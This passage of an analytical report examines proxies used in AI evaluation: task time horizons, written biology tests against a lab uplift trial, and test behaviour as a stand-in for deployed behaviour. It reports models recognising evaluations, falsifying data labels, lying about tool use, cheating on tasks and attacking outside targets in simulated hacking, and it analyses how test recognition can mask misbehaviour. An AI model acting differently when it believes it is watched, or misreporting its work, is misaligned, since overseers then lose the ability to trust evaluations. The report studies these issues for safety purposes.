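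AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to succeed rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. If a task needs a million tokens per hour of human time and the limit is 2.5 million, a model that can only manage ten-minute tasks will rarely reach the limit, but a model capable of ten-hour tasks will run out of tokens on anything longer than two and a half hours, and the evaluator will record a failure.

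Real tasks vary widely around this relation. Mythos Preview, for example, completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens. Extra tokens help less where a model can't check its own work. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. For software, the evidence is mixed. In March, AISI noted that METR's results suggested the gains from extra tokens might not extend to all software tasks. In July, however, it reported an improvement of about 25% on two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

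### Hacking tests that models have outgrown

AISI knows that its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what newer models can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons for keeping it. The limit makes models comparable over time, and without it their success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The suite's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time within the limit, and solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. AISI later reported a 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens. That is longer than any task in the suite as it stood in May, so the exact figure depends on the fitted curve.

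AISI now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. Models can outgrow these too. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. The networks were small and had no active defenders, so even a perfect result would not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

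Public tests of hacking have had the same problem. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, claims that his company's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He also thinks the field is very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

### Horizons on real research tasks

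OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its staff gave to AI agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These rates are much lower than METR's suite would suggest. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest measured horizon in March, implies success at about 70% of three-hour tasks and 60% of six-hour ones. Opus 4.6 is not an OpenAI model, so the comparison is rough, but a difference between companies is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

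The kind of work is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much of a researcher's work depends on knowledge of the project. Human reviewers are also stricter than automatic tests. METR found that code could pass its tests but not be fit to merge.

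Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of just under an hour in March and just over two hours by the autumn. That is a doubling time of five or six months, somewhat slower than recent estimates of about four months from test suites. The calculation uses only two data points for each date, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the agents' real progress was faster than this calculation suggests.

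Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. It finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The mix of tasks changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the slower growth reflects a slowdown in ability. It is clearer that the horizon is shorter on these internal tasks than on METR's, and a forecaster who reads a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of a researcher's usual work will overestimate current models.

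METR itself has moved towards other kinds of test. In September, it used five tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in assessing conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest results and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful.

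The same limit affects METR's recent study of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautions that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

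### Is the trend still informative?

In a note METR (2026) published in January, one of the measure's main authors set out its limits. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A company can't necessarily hand over four-hour jobs to a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The author could not say whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

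The note still defends the long-run trend, a doubling roughly every six or seven months, because an error that scales every horizon equally does not change the growth rate. If METR's horizons were all twice as long as they should be, a forecast of when models will reach month-long tasks would be too early by one doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues calculate is about 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long as they estimated, the same forecast would move by 4.8 years.

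This defence works best for errors that affect all models alike, such as using contractors instead of maintainers to time the tasks. But several of the 2026 problems mainly affect the newest models. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks and counting cheating as success both make recent progress look faster than it was, while a token limit set for older models makes it look slower.

METR's January revision shows how much the choice of tasks can change the recent trend. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the first GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

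Separate measurements agree that progress has been fast. In February AISI estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and its analysis of METR's software results gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two suites contain different tasks, so a few unusual tasks are unlikely to explain the agreement. But both suites consist of tasks that a computer can score, so they can't show whether horizons on less well-defined work are growing at the same rate.

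## Written biology tests as a stand-in for help in the laboratory

Developers also use proxies to judge whether a chatbot could enable a novice, someone with almost no laboratory training, to make a biological weapon. They want to estimate uplift, which is how much more a novice achieves with the model than with the internet alone. Nobody can test this with a real weapon, and even a safe imitation takes a staffed laboratory and many weeks. Developers therefore give the model written questions about laboratory work and compare its score with biologists' scores.

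### What a low score can rule out

Many of the questions describe a procedure that has gone wrong and ask how to fix it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the questions take this form because OpenAI believes a novice's main obstacles include troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up only by doing the work.

A model that can't answer the questions on these tests is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the same problems, so developers took a score well below the experts' as grounds for ruling the risk out. A high score doesn't establish the risk, because the novice still has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and do the work by hand. Anthropic applied this reasoning explicitly in its August 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.1, which had a section headed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's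 scale of increasingly strict safeguards.

An invented example shows how such a test can stop being useful without giving any wrong results. Suppose the test clears every model that does not score above the experts, and none of the models it clears would help a novice. Among 20 early models, four score above the experts, and one of those four would help a novice. The test correctly clears the other 16. Among 20 later models, 19 score above the experts, and five of those would help a novice. The test now clears one model and leaves the other 19 undecided, although 14 of them are harmless.

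### When models outscore experts

Real models reached this point in 2025. In a note published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would provide the kind of uplift that calls for them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year.

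A current example is OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The thresholds are OpenAI's estimates of how well a strong expert does on the tests. Astra's safety training makes it refuse some questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
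| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, on published procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. It thinks the last two may be saturated and is considering retiring them. On the other test above the threshold, the result depends entirely on how OpenAI treats refusals. Counting them as correct raises the score from 63.3% to 90%, a difference of 16 questions out of 60, and Astra would have to know the answers to at least 10 of those 16 to reach 80%. Counting refusals as correct is sensible when the aim is to rule out risk, but it makes a high score even weaker evidence that the model would help.

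Astra still scores below the experts on ProtocolQA. OpenAI doesn't conclude from this one result that Astra can't help in the laboratory. That conclusion would follow if each test measured a skill that a helpful model must have, but this assumption would be hard to justify, since a model that solves 41% of such problems might still help someone who can solve almost none.

### From the model's score to the novice's

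Written biology tests measure the model alone, whereas the risk involves a person using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Models working alone often did better still. On the virology test in the first row of the table, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices may have used weaker models than these, which would explain part of the gap. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that the novices also weren't getting the best out of the models they had.

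### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the remaining step, whether LLM assistance helps novices with hands-on work in the laboratory. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had been rare, short or limited to about ten people. Their study had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

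The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone on five laboratory tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. They got the goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

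The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The result surprised most people who had made predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

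People with models did better on some secondary measures. On the core task that participants completed most often, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059, just short of statistical significance). Those with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

### How much help could the trial have missed?

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not measure uplift precisely. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of 1.6% to 17% for the model group. The main result is therefore compatible with models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

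Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the rates they found were much lower. They calculate that, at those lower rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. It suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely for the models and novices in the trial.

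The estimate is well below the 4.16-fold improvement on written tasks, and the two intervals don't quite overlap. However, the ratios aren't directly comparable. On a task where 55% of people succeed without a model, for example, even perfect help could raise the success rate only 1.8-fold. The written and laboratory studies also used different participants and tasks.

The trial supports half of the original logic, that a high score doesn't guarantee much help, since models that outscored experts on written tests did not produce a large, clear benefit in the laboratory. It can't test the other half, that a low score means little help, because all its models were among the best of their time. That half remains plausible but has no direct experimental support.

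### Missing skill or wrong advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analyses the participants' notebooks and conversations and suggests that many of the failures had a cause other than a lack of manual skills. A lack of manual skills would be a natural explanation for the result, and it would mean that better models wouldn't change much, because no chatbot could give novices those skills.

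One core task begins with planning at a computer and continues with hands-on work. In the group with models, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and 56 of them made the right choice, according to the original analysis. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, which suggested that most people failed at the hands-on stage. But many had requested several options, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) finished the task.

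That figure may overestimate hands-on success for the whole group, because the people who planned badly might also have done worse in the laboratory. But about half of the 60 failed at a stage that required no manual skill, and the models had often given incorrect advice. One of the trial's authors told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

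Models that beat experts on written tests could still give novices bad advice, because experts write the test questions and supply the relevant details in technical language. Novices often don't know which details matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written requests much worse than models from 2026, which also no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts. The researchers expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

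### One trial for a changing set of models

Decisions in 2026 concern models much more advanced than those in the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last few days. OpenAI released Astra just over a year after the trial ended. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

The trial also provides only one point of comparison between written scores and laboratory results. Participants could switch between models, so there is no separate success rate for each one. To predict uplift from a stronger model's score, an evaluator would need to know how uplift changes as scores rise, and one group using a mixture of models can't show that. Uplift might stay small as scores rise, or it might grow quickly once models stop making the mistakes that derailed the planning stage.

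After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change if someone repeated the trial in 2026, giving a median forecast of 7% for the group with models. They hadn't seen the later analysis of the transcripts, and their first forecasts had been far too high, so they may have overcorrected.

Repeating the trial at the same size would answer only part of the question. If the internet group again succeeded about 6.6% of the time, the trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of that rate. About 76 in each would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, which is closer to the change that would alarm a safety team.

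Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, proposes running such trials about every six months to check the written tests, which developers could still run on every model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another set of biology tests. He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since a team of four spent over a year on the project. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so the results of even twice-yearly trials would usually be for models that were no longer the newest.

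Developers are building new proxies. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but a model's score on them still doesn't show what a novice could do with the model's help.

### How developers decide without a trial

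OpenAI treats Astra as having "High" biological capability, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and applies the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI does not claim to have shown that Astra has this capability. Its system card describes the classification as a precaution and notes that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

OpenAI still uses low scores to rule out risk at its next level, "Critical", which covers helping experts to develop new threats. In these tests, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, and its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. As with the older tests, nobody has shown how the scores relate to what people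 could achieve with the model.

OpenAI also retired two earlier tests at this level. In one, the name of a software setting contained a clue to the number of correct answers, and some versions of the model noticed it. The other graded a model's designs using another program's predictions, so a model could gain points by reproducing that program's mistakes.

Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). It treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so the harder decisions now concern CB-2. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that since February 2026 the company's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

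Anthropic bases many of its decisions on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In July, it decided that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Comparing models avoids repeating a full assessment, but the uncertainty about Mythos 5 also applies to the decision about Opus 5.

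### Safeguards before proof

Righetti argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous requests take months to develop and improve with use. A company that waited for proof would have to delay a release or rely on untested protections. He also warns that trials may underestimate the risk, because participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well and outside developers may later build tools that make the model more useful.

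The case for waiting is that the only large trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, while safeguards already hinder legitimate users. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested this trade-off for OpenAI. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that a biologist who relies on the model every day would notice.

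The trial is too small and its models too old to justify removing the safeguards from a 2026 model. It better supports making the safeguards more precise and running another trial soon. How long a developer can wait for the results depends partly on how it releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift, as Righetti's six-monthly schedule assumes. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't take back the copies, so it needs the evidence before release.

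## Test behaviour as a stand-in for behaviour in use

Developers also have to estimate how a model will behave after release, including whether it will lie to users about its work or take unauthorised actions. They put the model in test situations where it could misbehave and use its rate of misbehaviour there as a proxy for the rate in ordinary use. This assumes that a model acts in a test as it would in the same situation outside one.

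### How recognising a test biases the result

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real but in only 0.2% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 90% of tests, and it mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. Its rate of misbehaviour is then

in tests: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%

in use: 0.05 × 0.2% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.91%

The test understates the real rate fivefold. In general, the gap is

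rate in use − rate in tests = (d − f) × (b − a)

Here d is the share of tests that the model recognises, and f is the share of real situations that it mistakes for tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it believes it is in a test and at rate b when it doesn't.

If a model can't tell tests from real use, d equals f and the gap is zero. The assumption was therefore safer for earlier models that lacked this ability, although a test could still mislead if its situations were unlike real ones. The gap is also zero if the model recognises every test but behaves the same anyway. If the model is more careless when it thinks nothing is real, the test overstates the rate in real use.

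### How well models tell tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use and had them judge which were which. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

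*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on 500 chat conversations with 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. It gives the human score from the original study as 0.819. Gemini's 0.83 also covers transcripts other than chats, so it doesn't show that Gemini did better than people. The best open model scored 0.714, and 24 of the 37 scored above chance. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

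Some of these models were only recognising the format of a benchmark question. Nayan and colleagues also varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test prompts looked casual. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 dropped to about chance.

A model that knows only what benchmarks look like can still recognise most tests, because most tests look like benchmarks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations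 it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

### Recognising a test and saying so

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while taking one. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They separately counted any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model. The figures are percentages of transcripts.

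| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | States that it is an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of its own aims) | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-bench | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.5 |

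The first column hardly varies between tests, but the other two vary enormously. The zeros in the middle column are unsurprising, since SWE-bench and AIME don't test alignment.

A model's answers also reveal little about what it represents internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found in each a signal that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal on a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, about what a random internal measurement would give. The signal may partly reflect format, because the real prompts came from ordinary chats and the test prompts from benchmarks.

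Training can make a model more likely to say that it is being tested, even when developers aren't aiming for this. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines how this happened in an experimental version of o3 that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had reported on in September 2025. During a stretch of training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The model also thought more about grading and oversight in general. Longer reasoning doesn't explain this wider increase, which also occurred in a test where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

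The rates are higher for some models released in 2026. OpenAI's system card reports that, in Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra stated that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Anthropic reports significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models, and its card for Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's awareness as significant and not always stated. The online summary *Section 4a* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of behavioural audits.

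These percentages come from different tests and detectors, so they don't form a trend across companies. Even measurements of a single model can conflict. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more stated awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that reading a model's reasoning has also become a less certain check.

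### What a low rate of misbehaviour can show

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still considers Astra's low rates weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra often stated that it was being tested and Apollo had three days for testing.

The formula above helps to show how much falsification test recognition could hide. Suppose Astra falsifies labels as often as GPT-5.6 Sol when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognised half of the runs, it would still falsify labels in 18% of all runs. To reach 0.17%, it would have to recognise about 99.5% of the runs, most of them without saying so. Recognition that high may be possible, since GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test transcript when asked. Astra's result could reflect better behaviour, near-complete recognition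 or some of each, and counting how often the model says it is being tested can't show which.

Heidari and colleagues describe an outside organisation that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's stated awareness of being tested made the tests too unreliable.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The simplest experiment changes how a prompt describes the situation but keeps the task the same. Nayan and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair presented as real and the other as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the prompt was presented as real and 10.7% when it was presented as hypothetical. The share of clearly compliant answers hardly changed, because most of the refusals were replaced by ambiguous answers when the model stopped refusing.

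They also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The drop with a grader is what one would expect if models behave better when they know about a test, but compliance dropped slightly more when the situation was described as real. Both introductions may have made the request seem more serious. Changing the wording can alter what a request means as well as whether it looks like a test, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of recognition.

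OpenAI reports that, in experiments on o3, the model's awareness of alignment tests causally affected how often it misbehaved. This awareness need not reduce misbehaviour, because a model may correctly conclude that it is in a test but wrongly guess that the test rewards following harmful instructions. In one test, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but its rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end as at the start.

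Recognising a test might even make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in use. But OpenAI's card notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds in real incidents. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this belief affects behaviour.

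A change in behaviour also doesn't reveal the motive for it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some apparent scheming comes from models conforming to what they think researchers expect. In one open model, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those linked to scheming. The motive matters for choosing a remedy, but either one would make test behaviour a poor proxy for behaviour in use.

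### Suppressing the internal signal

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. They run it on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test, and average the differences in its internal activity to get a direction v. They then shift the activity h along that direction while the model answers:

h′ = h + λv

The sign of λ determines whether the shift strengthens or weakens the signal of being tested. If misbehaviour rises when the signal is weaker, the original test may have understated misbehaviour in use.

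Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere, according to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The results for Mythos Preview were similar, according to the summary page *Evaluation Awareness*. Even with the signal suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. Anthropic also describes the effects of awareness on Opus 4.8's behaviour as apparently modest.

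These results suggest that test recognition isn't hiding much misbehaviour, provided that the method removes that recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. Its researchers trained a model to put a marker in its output when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test. Telling this model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero, while shifting its internal activity reduced the rate less. Telling it that it was in deployment also had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can test a model that is already in use.

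The intervention can also affect safety directly. A direction that represents "this is a test" may overlap with one that represents "this request is harmful", so weakening one would also weaken the other. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that when awareness and safety behaviour change together, we cannot tell whether the loss of awareness changed the safety behaviour or the intervention changed both. Nayan and colleagues shifted the model along random directions for comparison, which rules out general disruption but not this overlap. Anthropic raises the related possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real users, and results with awareness suppressed would understate its safety in use.

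### Tests built from real conversations

Another approach is to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They use the share of these replies that contain a given kind of misbehaviour as their prediction of its rate after release. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

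After release, they check the prediction by applying the same automatic grader to real replies. Their study covers four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final predictions before looking at the observed rates, though after the model was in use. The table shows two of the better predictions and two of the worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

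| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The prediction was 21 times too low, and assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much more accurate.

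Across three releases, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though the rates ranged from less than one to more than 300 per 100,000. A baseline that assumes rates stay the same is a tougher comparison. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

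The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of harmful content changed by at least that factor. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation software and the live product, not from using conversations with an older model. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the suspected main cause. Grading errors are harder to detect because GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses the same misbehaviour in both, the prediction will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

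Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's chat data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose using public chats instead. In the main study, predictions from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

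### Agents and rare failures

An agent that edits files and runs programs is harder to simulate, because each step depends on what its tools return. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the relevant code and records of past tool use. With these aids, a judge trying to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

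The simulation was less convincing for Astra, at 42.6%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original transcripts, which came from several models. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was slightly larger in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, so stated awareness doesn't explain it, though unstated awareness still could.

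Even a perfectly realistic simulation would miss most very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. New abilities may also lead people to use a model in ways that don't appear in earlier conversations. To find severe but rare failures, developers still have to construct situations that might provoke them, and models are far more likely to recognise those situations as tests.

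## How the limits of a proxy are found and checked

Medical researchers have used proxies for much longer than AI developers have, and have worked out in detail what a proxy must do before anyone should trust it. A trial that measures survival can take many years, so researchers often measure something they can observe sooner, such as tumour growth. They call this earlier measure a surrogate endpoint and the outcome that matters to patients the clinical endpoint.

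### What a surrogate has to do

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal study of surrogates to a 1989 paper by the statistician Ross Prentice. He required that a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for its effect on the clinical endpoint. Researchers usually check four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the clinical endpoint.
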